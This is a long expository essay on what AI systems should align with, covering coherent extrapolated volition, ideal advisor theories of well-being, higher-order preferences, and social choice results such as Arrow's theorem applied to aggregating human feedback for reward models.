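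The system mostly holds back where people's wishes do not cohere. If the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it keeps their options open and waits. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, it calls a programmer or shuts down rather than guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, gives the example of people who all want not to be eaten by a machine that maximises paperclips but who disagree about pizza toppings. The system should protect them from the machine and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

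But a meal planner can't always hold back, because it has to suggest something for breakfast. Arbital considers someone choosing a pizza topping who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could give her the topping she would pick from all three, or the one she would enjoy most, or let her choose and only make sure that the pizza isn't poisonous. It could also work out what she would ask for after learning that her preferences go in a circle. If her answer depends heavily on how someone explains the circle to her, the helper should go back to one of the simpler methods. These methods are all reasonable, but they can lead to different toppings, so a designer still has to choose among them.

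Giving more influence to strong preferences protects minorities, though it can also give them too much power. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, delegates for different views bargain over what to do, and in its original form a randomly chosen delegate dictates the outcome if bargaining fails. In a 2023 addition to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing a serious problem. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If everyone else would choose heaven, the value of failed bargaining to an ordinary person is

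0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (-100) = -0.01.

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand all the world's resources in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who might miss this problem, possibly including himself, is not reliably clever enough to implement the proposal.

The majority may be the problem instead. Arbital describes a hypothetical world in which 90% of people, even after ideal reflection, would happily own artificial beings as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests extrapolating the project's contributors separately and letting them approve or reject humanity's result. If they reject it, the system runs the extrapolation again without those who would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power. This might prevent the disaster, but it gives a veto to the people who built the system, and Yudkowsky originally wanted programmers to have no more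 say than anyone else.

Yudkowsky intended the first extrapolation as an "initial dynamic", a procedure good enough to find out what procedure people would rather have, and not as humanity's permanent constitution. In the 2004 essay, he demoted his own rules about coherence two days after writing them, because a system that requires compromise about everything makes compromise almost impossible to get rid of. Arbital adds that extrapolated volition is far too difficult a target for a project's first advanced AI system, partly because even a phrase like "know more" is complicated and depends on values.

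### Ideal advisors and reflective equilibrium

Philosophers had developed similar ideas to explain what it means for something to be good for a person. The simplest version is that something is good for you if you would desire it with full information. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, which compares this literature with Yudkowsky's proposal, gives a counterexample. Someone who wants to go to a film would benefit from looking up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows the time, so she has no desire to look it up.

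Peter Railton's (1986) solution was to make the informed self an advisor. In his account, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their actual situation with full and vivid knowledge of themselves and their circumstances, and no errors in reasoning. The advisor has to allow for the person's limitations. For example, a dieter's informed self might easily resist bacon but still tell the dieter not to keep any in the house.

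John Rawls also tied a person's good to the plan she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. His better-known idea is reflective equilibrium, in which someone compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises either until they fit. Suppose the dieter believes that looks should never influence her choices, but doesn't regret buying a flattering coat. She could weaken the principle or come to regret the purchase. Learning more about coats wouldn't settle which to do, so reflective equilibrium depends less on information than Railton's account does and more on how she balances what she already thinks.

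*Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks of these theories a version of an old question from Plato: is something good for me because my idealised self would choose it, or would he choose it because it is good for me? Sobel (2009) explains in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that subjectivists about well-being think a person's attitudes make things good for her. If they are right, an ideal advisor has no independent fact to get right, but if they are wrong, we could at least in principle judge a method of reflection by how well it finds the truth.

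*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* points out that Yudkowsky's proposal is meant to help an AI system learn what is good for people accurately enough to act. The proposal therefore doesn't need to define value, and it may still be useful even if it fails in some strange cases that would discredit a definition.

### Whether the advisor speaks for the person

Rosati (1995) argues against these theories, which she describes as an attempt to lift people out of their limited perspectives into a bird's-eye view. Norlin's (1995) *Review of Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* illustrates one of her objections with a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor, an imaginary version of her, needs empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but the woman herself may lack it. The advisor might then want her to be gentler, but she has no obvious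 reason to care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it.

Rosati also doubts that a fully informed advisor is possible. Someone can compare licorice ice cream with peach without becoming a different person, but it is harder to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity, because fully appreciating either life takes a particular kind of character. An advisor who could appreciate both might not have a character of her own on which to base a preference.

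Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He objects that a person's outlook changes, so the fully informed versions of her at 30 and at 50 may give conflicting advice. He also claims that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one may bias a person's view of the next. Her fully informed advisor would therefore have to live each life, forget it before starting another, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very unlike living it, and the process might drive the advisor mad. Finally, he argues that an advisor used to near-perfection might see her ordinary self as we might see our own life after severe brain damage, and decide that she would be better off dead.

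Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's more general diagnosis that these theories remove limitations that help shape how we value things. Much of the pleasure of getting to know a friend, for example, depends on not already knowing everything he will say.

The best replies keep the advisor closer to the actual person. Norlin suggests that the advisor should know everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know, and thinks Rosati might accept this. He also observes that Rosati shows only that an advisor who knows everything is very hard to imagine. Beaulieu (1997) answers the worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among her motivations, so that the advisor considers who she wants to be as well as what she currently desires. Both changes make the advice easier for the person to recognise as her own, but they also leave more of her blind spots in place.

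*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* addresses the problem of conflicting voices by proposing a parliament in which many extrapolated versions of the person vote and bargain. Each version lives only one life, so none has to lose and regain her memory. The weakness is that no version can compare her own life with all the others. How the members are selected also matters. If most of a person's possible lives would drive her insane, a randomly chosen parliament could be dominated by insane versions of her.

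In the discussion below that piece, Yudkowsky rejected the assumption that the best judge of a life is someone who has felt its desires. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was wonderful, and he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give him any. He would have the advisor judge possible lives by his present values. He also traced the "better off dead" problem to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position, with losses counting two to two and a half times as much as gains. An advisor with consistent preferences would judge the outcomes themselves, and so wouldn't see an ordinary life as a terrible loss. These are good answers to Sobel, but the answer about heroin depends on knowing which of Yudkowsky's present values to judge by, and extrapolation was supposed to help find that out.

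An advisor may also know things it can't explain. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that a person's informed self can't reasonably want the person to want something that would be irrational for them to want, and that what is rational for them depends on what the informed self could reliably convey. He uses this argument against Railton's definition, but it is also a reason to treat short-distance extrapolations differently from long-distance ones, because the dieter could come to share the reasons for the short-distance ones but not for the long-distance ones.

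Philosophers still disagree about how serious these objections are. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, defends the broader family of views that includes ideal advisor theories.

### Choosing a way to reflect

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith long treated some version of this view as his best guess about value, but came to doubt that it could give anyone a single authoritative standard. He compares people with an imaginary robot whose designers have written "maximise paperclips" into it. One could read the robot's values directly, without idealising it, and then check that it still wanted paperclips after being made cleverer and better informed. People have a tangle of desires, beliefs and habits instead. Reflection is supposed to turn that tangle into values, so there is no finished set against which to check the result.

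Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. She now regards reading it as brainwashing, but afterwards she would call it an insight. An idealised version of her that has read everything will have read this novel, and the facts don't determine whether that makes it a better or worse guide.

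A much more intelligent version of a person may want things that the person can't understand. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light. It can't explain why, except to say that the appeal is a bit like happiness. The present Carlsmith would prefer a field of happy puppies. The imagined version may see something precious that he can't, or its values may have become alien to his, even though it started out as him.

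One way to choose a reflection procedure is to look for one that is best for everybody. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but someone could learn the same facts in a different order and end up with different values. The dieter might come to love food more or discipline more, depending on whether she spent years among cooks before or after studying medicine. Learning facts also doesn't determine what she should want for its own sake. If she is torn between pleasure and self-control now, she may still be torn with perfect knowledge, although she would understand exactly what each choice involved.

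Another way would be to let the person choose how to reflect. But she may have conflicting views about that too, and her current opinions about reflection would not get the scrutiny that her other views get. Some people would choose a process that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant forever. Replying that they wouldn't choose it if they were better informed relies on an idealised version of them before anyone has said how to idealise. The resulting self's approval of the process isn't enough to justify it either, because someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips could approve of the brainwashing for making him want them.

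Reflection also has no natural stopping point. If ten copies of Carlsmith thinking for a thousand years would be a good authority, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might catch their mistakes. Carlsmith can always imagine adding another layer of checking.

Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He wrote that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints, each the best by its own standard, and that this was acceptable if people ended up somewhere good to live. He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the extrapolated future and answer only yes or no. But horror at the result is weak evidence that the procedure went wrong. An American from 1800 who saw the year 2000 would have been shocked by some of its moral progress, including the acceptance of interracial marriage, which would have repelled even most abolitionists.

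Carlsmith's argument leaves room for a more modest use of idealisation. He doesn't rule out that different procedures would converge. Even if they don't, hardly any plausible reflection would lead him to spend his life eating bricks or torturing cats, so he can be confident that these would be mistakes. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisors whom a person may follow or reject. When a friend worried that his own idealised self might be a villain like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend would be free to refuse that self's values.

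This advice suits a person better than a system with one chance to act on everyone's behalf. The system could show the dieter several of her possible reflected selves and ask which she trusts, but it would still be relying on her present judgement. In a reply to Carlsmith, one reader argued that following reflection helps if procedures converge and does no harm if they don't, but only for people whose values are still unsettled. Someone with firm convictions could give up something she cares about for the result of a fairly arbitrary procedure.

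### Whether a higher-order preference should win

Yudkowsky's extrapolation gives a special role to what people wish they wanted. Harry Frankfurt gave the classic reason for doing so. He argued that an addict who wants his craving not to move him identifies with his desire to abstain and withdraws from his desire for the drug. If he takes the drug anyway, the craving moves him as an outside force would. His second-order volition, meaning his desire about which desire should move him, has authority because it shows which one he identifies with, even if the craving is stronger.

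Gary Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, replied that a second-order desire is still only a desire. Adding one to a conflict adds another competing desire, and Frankfurt has to explain why that desire should settle the conflict. A person might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, just as a wanton does not care which of his first-order desires does. Appealing to third-order desires would raise the same question about those. Watson instead distinguished what people want from what they judge to be worth wanting. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in doing so.

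Sometimes the first-order preference seems clearly better. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that this is stealing, and he reproaches himself for being too weak to turn Jim in. If he could become the boy he thinks he should be, he would send Jim back. Most readers are glad that his affection for Jim stops him.

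A defender of idealisation can reply that Huck would abandon his ideal if he knew more about slavery and had considered better arguments, which is probably true. But someone who understood all the relevant facts could still admire ruthlessness and wish that he felt less pity. That wish would have the same structure as the addict's wish to be free of the drug.

These cases differ in the reasons behind the wish. The addict may have seen what the drug does to him, while Huck has taken his ideal from a society that keeps slaves. Neither fact depends on the level of the preference. The dieter, too, might have decided to care less about her looks after years of experience or after reading one magazine article. Armstrong allows for this by giving meta-preferences weights and letting other preferences outweigh them, but setting the weights requires some way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

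### A settlement or its parts

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, asks what an AI system should align with if parts of a person's mind want different things. He compares the person to a corporation. An outsider could observe what the corporation does, or ask through its official channels and let its members settle their differences internally. The outsider could also study the members and try to serve each one directly, or ask the corporation how it wants others to learn its preferences.

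If the dieter tells the system to plan bacon only for weekends, she may be stating a compromise she has reached between her appetite, her vanity and her concern for her health. Respecting it leaves her in charge of such compromises. But the part of her that speaks may not represent the other parts fairly. A system that considered each part directly could notice a neglected one, but it would then be reopening a compromise she had already made and deciding for itself how much each part should count.

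Kulveit doubts that meta-preferences would settle which approach to take. He thinks suitable questions could lead a person to identify with her explicit reasoning and want a system that respected formal rules of consistency. Different questions might lead the same person to put love, joy and the less articulate parts of her mind first. Either way, she would consistently endorse the approach that matched her answers. Armstrong replied that this was almost certainly true, and was why he wanted to preserve all of a person's meta-preferences to some degree. Doing so would keep either side from vanishing completely, but the wording of the questions could still affect how much weight each side received.

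### Fixing values before philosophy has matured

Wei Dai, who has written about philosophical problems in AI alignment, objected that Armstrong's agenda assumes an answer to an unsettled philosophical question. Armstrong builds values out of people's attitudes, but moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone's attitudes are. Dai gave the example of total hedonic utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest possible surplus of pleasure over pain. If that theory were true, Armstrong's synthesis might devote only a small fraction of the universe's resources to what actually mattered, which Dai considered a terrible outcome. He was too uncertain about the theory to support a plan that depended on its being false.

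Dai also worried about the meta-preferences that would guide the synthesis. He would be less concerned if Armstrong applied the method to someone like the moral philosopher William MacAskill, but many people have meta-preferences that seem terrible to him. Others have meta-preferences that differ enough to lead to conflicting values, and if there is one moral truth, they can't all be right. Dai therefore thought that avoiding disaster might require "metaphilosophical paternalism", in which a system protects people from their own bad ways of working out what to value.

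Armstrong answered that he would give more weight to someone's ordinary preferences where her meta-preferences were terrible. This would have helped Huck, whose affection was a better guide than his ideals. But someone has to identify the terrible meta-preferences, and the person who holds them usually thinks they are fine. This raises Dai's objection again, now as a question about whose judgement the system should use.

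Armstrong was more dismissive of moral realism. He said the idea seemed less coherent the more he worked on it, and asked realists to define their terms and start proving their claims. He also suggested that different people might have different moral truths. If strong evidence for a moral theory appeared, designers could add the theory to the synthesis, or tell people about it and let their preferences change in response. He was aiming for an adequate result and didn't think a best one existed, so he was willing to include some realist assumptions. He expected these to shift the outcome only slightly, from one adequate result to another.

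Dai can't accept that last point without giving up his argument. A future that is adequate by people's present standards might be a disaster by the standards of the true theory, if there is one. Armstrong's willingness to respond to evidence helps only if the evidence arrives before the system fixes the utility function.

For this reason Dai cared about when developers fixed human values, as well as whether they got them right. He hoped, without much confidence, that philosophers would find a method that most thoughtful people recognised as right, as mathematicians and scientists largely had. If they didn't, he wanted global coordination to relieve the competitive pressure that might lead developers to fix values too soon. He argued that without a race to build advanced AI, nobody would need a scheme like Armstrong's before those questions had answers.

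Dai pressed the point with the example of MacAskill, who tries to work out his values by doing philosophy. To respect that meta-preference, a system would apparently have to learn to do philosophy itself. Armstrong said that one could simulate MacAskill until he found a method he was happy with, or search for a description of a method he would accept. But Armstrong expected his own procedure to produce a rougher result that MacAskill would understand but find somewhat ad hoc. He saw this as part of aiming for an adequate result. Dai thought it would mean stopping MacAskill's philosophical work before it was finished.

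Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people who wait still have to choose, because at some point they must hand control to a procedure they have specified in advance. Deciding whether they have found the right way to do philosophy also takes the same fallible judgement as deciding what to value. This weakens the case for waiting until philosophy is complete, but there is still reason to avoid irreversible decisions. Waiting would lose time if Dai is wrong about moral truth, and things could go wrong in the meantime, but nobody could correct a permanent synthesis if Armstrong is wrong. Yudkowsky's idea of an initial procedure that can replace itself is meant to reduce that danger, although the first version would still determine which replacements it accepted.

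## Treating the problem as a vote

People may disagree even after long reflection, and an AI system would still need some way to act. Social choice theory studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision, and it assumes that disagreement will last. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should use this theory and choose their rule openly.

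Conitzer and colleagues object to how developers now handle disagreement. Developers who train a reward model on many people's comparisons usually assume that everyone is judging by the same standard, with some noise. If people actually want different things, training still merges their answers, by a rule that nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues propose that several people rank the same AI responses, that a stated voting rule combine their rankings, and that the reward model learn from the result. Alternatively, developers could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a response, then simulate a vote by a representative sample of the people the system affects. The system could even run this simulated vote each time it answered a question.

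### Majorities that go round in a circle

The obvious rule is to compare options two at a time and choose the one the majority prefers. Suppose nine people vote on how a chatbot should answer a medical question. It could give direct advice (A), explain the user's choices (B), or refer the user to a doctor (C).

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
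| 3 | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B |

A beats B by 6 votes to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No option beats every other option head to head, so there is no Condorcet winner. Whichever answer the chatbot gives, most voters would prefer a different one.

The "voters" can also be one person's criteria, as in Kenneth May's example. The dieter would have the same cycle if pleasure had four votes, health three and convenience two, and these criteria ranked bacon (A), eggs (B) and toast (C) as the three rows do. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles could vote on a chatbot's responses in the same way. They note that philosophers of science have treated theoretical virtues such as simplicity as voters choosing between theories.

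Majorities can also contradict each other on yes-or-no questions. Suppose three evaluators agree that a chatbot should give an answer only if it is both safe and helpful. One thinks an answer is safe but unhelpful, another thinks it is helpful but unsafe, and the third thinks it is both safe and helpful. Most of them consider the answer safe and most consider it helpful, but most also think the chatbot shouldn't give it.

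### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond majority voting. His theorem involves five conditions on rules that turn voters' rankings, which may include ties, into a collective result.

- Collective ranking: the result compares every pair of options and is transitive, so it contains no cycles.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
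- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones, whatever everyone else prefers.

If there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one, no rule satisfies all five conditions. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) states this equivalently as a result that any rule satisfying the first four conditions has a dictator. Pairwise majority voting fails only the first condition, and it does so whenever majority preferences form a cycle.

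The nine voters can show why the conditions conflict. A group is decisive if the collective ranking must put one option above another whenever everyone in the group does. By unanimity, all the voters together are decisive. Suppose the seven voters in the first two rows of the table are also decisive. They all prefer B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C.

If the combined ranking puts A below B, the three voters with the ranking B, C, A prevail on A and B against the other six. If it puts A level with B or above it, then A is also above C, because B is above C and the ranking is transitive. The four voters with the ranking A, B, C then prevail on A and C against the other five. In both cases a smaller group prevails alone. By independence, that group would prevail on those two options again however anyone ranked the third.

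The group can then decide other pairs too. Suppose the four voters can always get A ranked above C, even when everyone else disagrees. Let them rank A first, C second and B third, while the other five put C first and rank A and B however they like. The collective ranking has A above C because the four prevail, and C above B because everyone agrees, so it must also have A above B, even if the other five all prefer B to A. Similar steps show that the four are decisive on every pair. We can then split the four in the same way, and continue until one voter decides everything.

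The proof needs a finite number of voters because otherwise the splitting might never reach a single person. *Comparing and Contrasting Arrow's Impossibility Theorem and Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2025) cites Peter Fishburn's proof that a dictator is not inevitable among infinitely many voters, but this is little help to an AI developer, who combines the preferences of a finite number of people.

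### What each condition is worth

A dictator is sometimes acceptable. If a personal assistant always follows its owner's preferences, the owner is a dictator, but few people would object when the matter affects only the owner. Among one person's criteria, a dictator would be a criterion that decides every comparison in which it favors one option, as when someone always puts health first. For a chatbot with millions of users, however, a dictator would be one person whose opinions overrode everyone else's.

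A system without unanimity might give one response even though every voter preferred another available one. A developer who bans certain answers regardless of what users prefer gives up unanimity, and may have good reasons.

Without a collective ranking, the system might have several acceptable options and no way to compare them, or no best option. Slightly relaxing the requirement for a full ranking doesn't help much. Conitzer and colleagues report that rules based on rankings still tend to give power to a small group, or to individuals who can each veto a result, unless the rules weaken independence.

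We could drop the condition of unrestricted domain if people's preferences followed a suitable pattern. The best known is single-peaked preferences, where the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from her favourite. The chatbot's three answers run from least to most cautious. If the two voters in the bottom row ranked them C, B, A, then B would beat A by 5 to 4 and C by 7 to 2. B is the favourite of the median voter, the fifth of nine when we line people up by their favourites. With single-peaked preferences and an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite always beats every alternative.

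In the original example, those two voters prefer either extreme to the middle. Reordering the answers wouldn't help, because each answer is last for somebody, and nobody with single-peaked preferences over three options can rank the middle one last. A system that relied on this pattern would work well for questions such as how cautious to be, but would need another rule when people cared about several things at once.

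*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) notes that Arrow's theorem applies to deterministic rules, and instead uses a rule that can choose at random. A rule could also avoid the theorem by using how strongly people prefer one option to another, but this requires a common scale for different people's preferences.

### Giving up independence

Most practical voting rules violate independence. Under the Borda rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it. The nine voters give A and B 10 points each and C 7. If C were unavailable, A would beat B by 6 to 3, so A and B tie only because C, which loses, is on the ballot.

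*Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, describes a weaker form of independence that the Borda rule does satisfy. It allows the group's ranking of two options to depend on how many others each voter places between them, as well as on which of the two she prefers. This is reasonable if more options in between indicate a stronger preference, but a voter can place ten options between two that she likes almost equally. Under some conditions, reward models behave much like the Borda rule, whether or not their developers intended it.

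Other rules keep as many majority decisions as they can. Ranked pairs, which the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and drops any that would complete a cycle. In the example, it keeps B over C (7 to 2) and A over B (6 to 3). Adding C over A (5 to 4) would complete a cycle, so the rule drops it and ranks the options A, B, C. It considers each pair once, so it always finishes, although it needs a way to break ties between equally large majorities.

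John Kemeny's rule instead chooses the ranking that disagrees with the fewest comparisons on the voters' ballots. The ranking A, B, C disagrees with 10 of the 27 comparisons. The runner-up, B, C, A, disagrees with 12, so Kemeny's rule also returns A, B, C. The calculation can take impractically long when there are many options.

Markus Schulze's rule compares chains of majorities, where a chain's strength is the size of its smallest majority. A beats B directly with 6 votes. The only chain from B to A goes through C. B beats C with 7 votes and C beats A with 5, so this chain has a strength of 5, and A ranks above B. A also ranks above C, because the chain from A to C through B has a strength of 6, while C beats A directly with only 5 votes. B ranks above C, so the result is again A, B, C. Schulze's rule is quick to compute even with many options.

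With three options and no ties, these rules all drop the smallest majority in a cycle. This is a sensible compromise, because only five voters prefer C to the winner, A, whereas six prefer A to B and seven prefer B to C. But C would beat A if B were unavailable, so adding B changes the chatbot's answer from C to A even though the chatbot doesn't use B.

With more complicated ballots, the choice of rule can determine the winner. In a 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, C wins under Borda, B wins under ranked pairs, and A wins under instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices. Each rule treats every voter equally, and the ballots don't determine which rule a developer should use. This is a good reason to choose the rule in public before seeing the result.

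The intended use can narrow the choice of voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues imagine a group in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors separately, its supporters may split 26% to 26%, leaving the Indian restaurant with the most first choices, at 48%. A chatbot often produces several versions of nearly the same answer, so developers have reason to prefer a rule that such duplicates don't affect. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule meet this requirement, but Borda fails it badly.

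### Reasons to misreport

All of this assumes that voters report their preferences honestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that always pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and voters may submit any ranking, then either the rule has a dictator or some voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

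Suppose the chatbot uses the Borda rule and breaks the tie between A and B in favour of B. One of the four voters whose true ranking is A, B, C can submit A, C, B instead. B falls to 9 points, C rises to 8, and A wins with 10. But if all four do this, C, the answer they like least, wins with 11 points.

Rules that break cycles are vulnerable too. Under ranked pairs, the three voters who prefer B could see that A was going to win and agree to put C first. C, which they prefer to A, would then win as the first choice of five of the nine voters.

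Conitzer and colleagues describe how this could affect ratings of AI responses. An evaluator who thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 may expect two others to give it 6. If the developer takes the average, honest ratings produce a 5, but the evaluator can bring it down to 4 by reporting 0. If the developer takes the median, the result is 6 either way. Under the median rule, an evaluator who wants the final rating to be as close as possible to her own can never gain by lying. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that voters can hold any ranking. Her preferences are single-peaked, which rules some rankings out.

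A vote is also harder to manipulate when voters know little about how others will vote or which rule will apply. But keeping the rule secret would defeat the purpose of choosing it openly. Conitzer and colleagues compare relying on voters' ignorance to trying to secure a computer by hiding how it works.

### Preferences about other people's choices

Perhaps some decisions should not go to a vote. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even minimal protection for private choices can conflict with unanimity. In his example, as *Aggregation* retells it, two people, Prude and Lewd, could read the only copy of a scandalous book. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd most wants Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

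If reading is a private matter, each man decides whether he reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so nobody reading it beats Prude reading it. Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so Lewd reading it beats nobody reading it. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so if unanimity decides that comparison, Prude reading it beats Lewd reading it, and the three results form a cycle.

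Sen proved that no rule can choose an option for every possible set of preferences, respect unanimity, and let at least two people each decide one private matter. His proof assumes neither independence nor a transitive result.

The conflict arises because both men have what *Aggregation* calls nosy preferences, which concern what happens to other people. One response is to ignore what each man wants the other to read. They then no longer agree that Prude should have the book, and Lewd reads it.

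The economist John Harsanyi, who argued for adding up people's utilities, wanted to exclude antisocial preferences such as sadism, envy and malice. He based utilitarian ethics on goodwill towards others, and goodwill towards a sadist doesn't require anyone to help him hurt people. The sadist's other preferences would still count in full. The political theorist Robert Goodin argued for "laundering" preferences before combining them, rather than relying only on limits to what society may do afterwards. Armstrong has considered removing hostile preferences before combining people's utility functions. Such a filter would help with the bargaining problem that Yudkowsky credits to Cederborg, where 1% of people can extort everyone else because they want to create a hell. If their wish for others to suffer counted for nothing, they could not use it as a threat.

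But someone has to decide which preferences are hostile. Not wanting a stranger to have bomb-making instructions is also a nosy preference, but a sensible one. People who want to keep a certain group out of public life may consider that wish decent, even if the group sees it as malicious. A designer who removes one of these preferences and keeps the other has made a moral judgement before anyone votes. Conitzer and colleagues similarly worry that someone could use corrections for bias in people's answers to get rid of inconvenient feedback.

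The case for a filter is strongest where people want others to suffer for its own sake and weakest where they have reasons that others could share. Many intrusive preferences fall in between, and for these, giving people control over their own affairs may work better than trying to judge their motives. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, describe someone who considers nudity wrong and wants a smartphone to block images of it. They think that a vote of all users on what is acceptable would violate this person's autonomy. The phone can follow its owner's wishes without settling what anyone else may see, but this is harder for a public platform or a self-driving car, which affects more people.

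### What a voting rule leaves open

Using a voting rule also requires choosing the voters and finding out what they think. Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), makes this his main criticism of voting approaches. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he argues that society has no single overall ethical view for a machine to discover. Designers must decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Different decisions can produce very different systems, some of them catastrophic.

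Self-driving cars illustrate the problem of standing. Passengers may want to travel fast, while almost everyone else would benefit from cars that use less energy. Baum cites a study by Mersky and Samaras finding that energy efficiency per mile varied by 13% depending on how a car was programmed. If the car learns its driving style only from its passengers, nobody else has standing. Children pose another problem, since about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. Future generations can't vote either, though they may vastly outnumber the living. Baum also considers excluding dangerous people from the process, but notes that ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed greatly over time.

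Designers can't leave these decisions to the process itself. A group could vote on who should vote, but someone must first decide who takes part in that vote and how to count it. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. He concludes that holding a vote doesn't let designers avoid imposing their ethics or thinking about ethics.

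Conitzer and colleagues already accept much of this. They discuss which rule to use, but also whom to ask and in what form, and they suggest borrowing the methods used to select representative citizens' assemblies. They also question whether AI developers should count everyone equally, since some evaluators may know more than others or may repeat what others think. Designers still have to make such decisions themselves, though they can use research on voting to carry them out and to see their consequences.

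Another reply is that a vote might make a system's rules legitimate even if the voting procedure isn't morally neutral. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about morality and about whether it has correct answers. If developers knew the right answers, they could justify a system's rules by showing that the rules were correct. Since they don't, they might instead justify the rules politically, by giving everyone affected a say.

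The argument for a vote is incomplete. Steingrüber and Baum think its most promising version holds that a vote prevents some people from illegitimately coercing others. Its defenders would have to show that the design of an AI system can coerce its users, that this coercion would be illegitimate without a vote, that a vote would make it legitimate, and that rule by moral experts could not. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation.

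They are also cautious about the claim that crowds make better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows, if the voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. Moral experts could use the same theorem to justify a vote among themselves. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which people who turn to voting because they are morally uncertain may doubt.

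Seth Baum's argument shows that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by using a vote, but it doesn't show that they should avoid voting. He accepts that a designer who builds in a fixed moral theory must also decide whose interests count. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik agree with him that aggregation moves moral decisions elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. They still want designers to use it, but to state their assumptions openly and be willing to revise them.

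Openness, an honest count and an excellent voting rule would not prevent or reveal every abuse. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) observes that people could bias a system by changing the values it aggregates. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem concerns voters who misstate their views, but propaganda can change what people sincerely want. According to GCRI's summary, manipulators could even change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide.

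### Whether the theorems rule out democratic alignment

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) draws much stronger conclusions from Arrow's and Sen's theorems. He claims that no unique voting rule lets developers train a system from human feedback while respecting democratic norms, by which he means treating all raters equally. He also claims that a system trained democratically will always violate some users' private ethical preferences, so that universal alignment by this method is impossible. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build systems for particular groups of users.

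Mishra's conclusion doesn't follow from Arrow's theorem. Borda and ranked pairs treat every voter equally and return a ranking. The theorem implies that they must violate one of the other conditions, and both violate independence. To show that this is a failure of democracy, Mishra would have to argue that independence is a democratic norm, and it seems much less important than equal treatment. Several reasonable rules exist and can select different winners, which is a reason to disclose the rule, as Mishra recommends, but doesn't make a democratic choice impossible.

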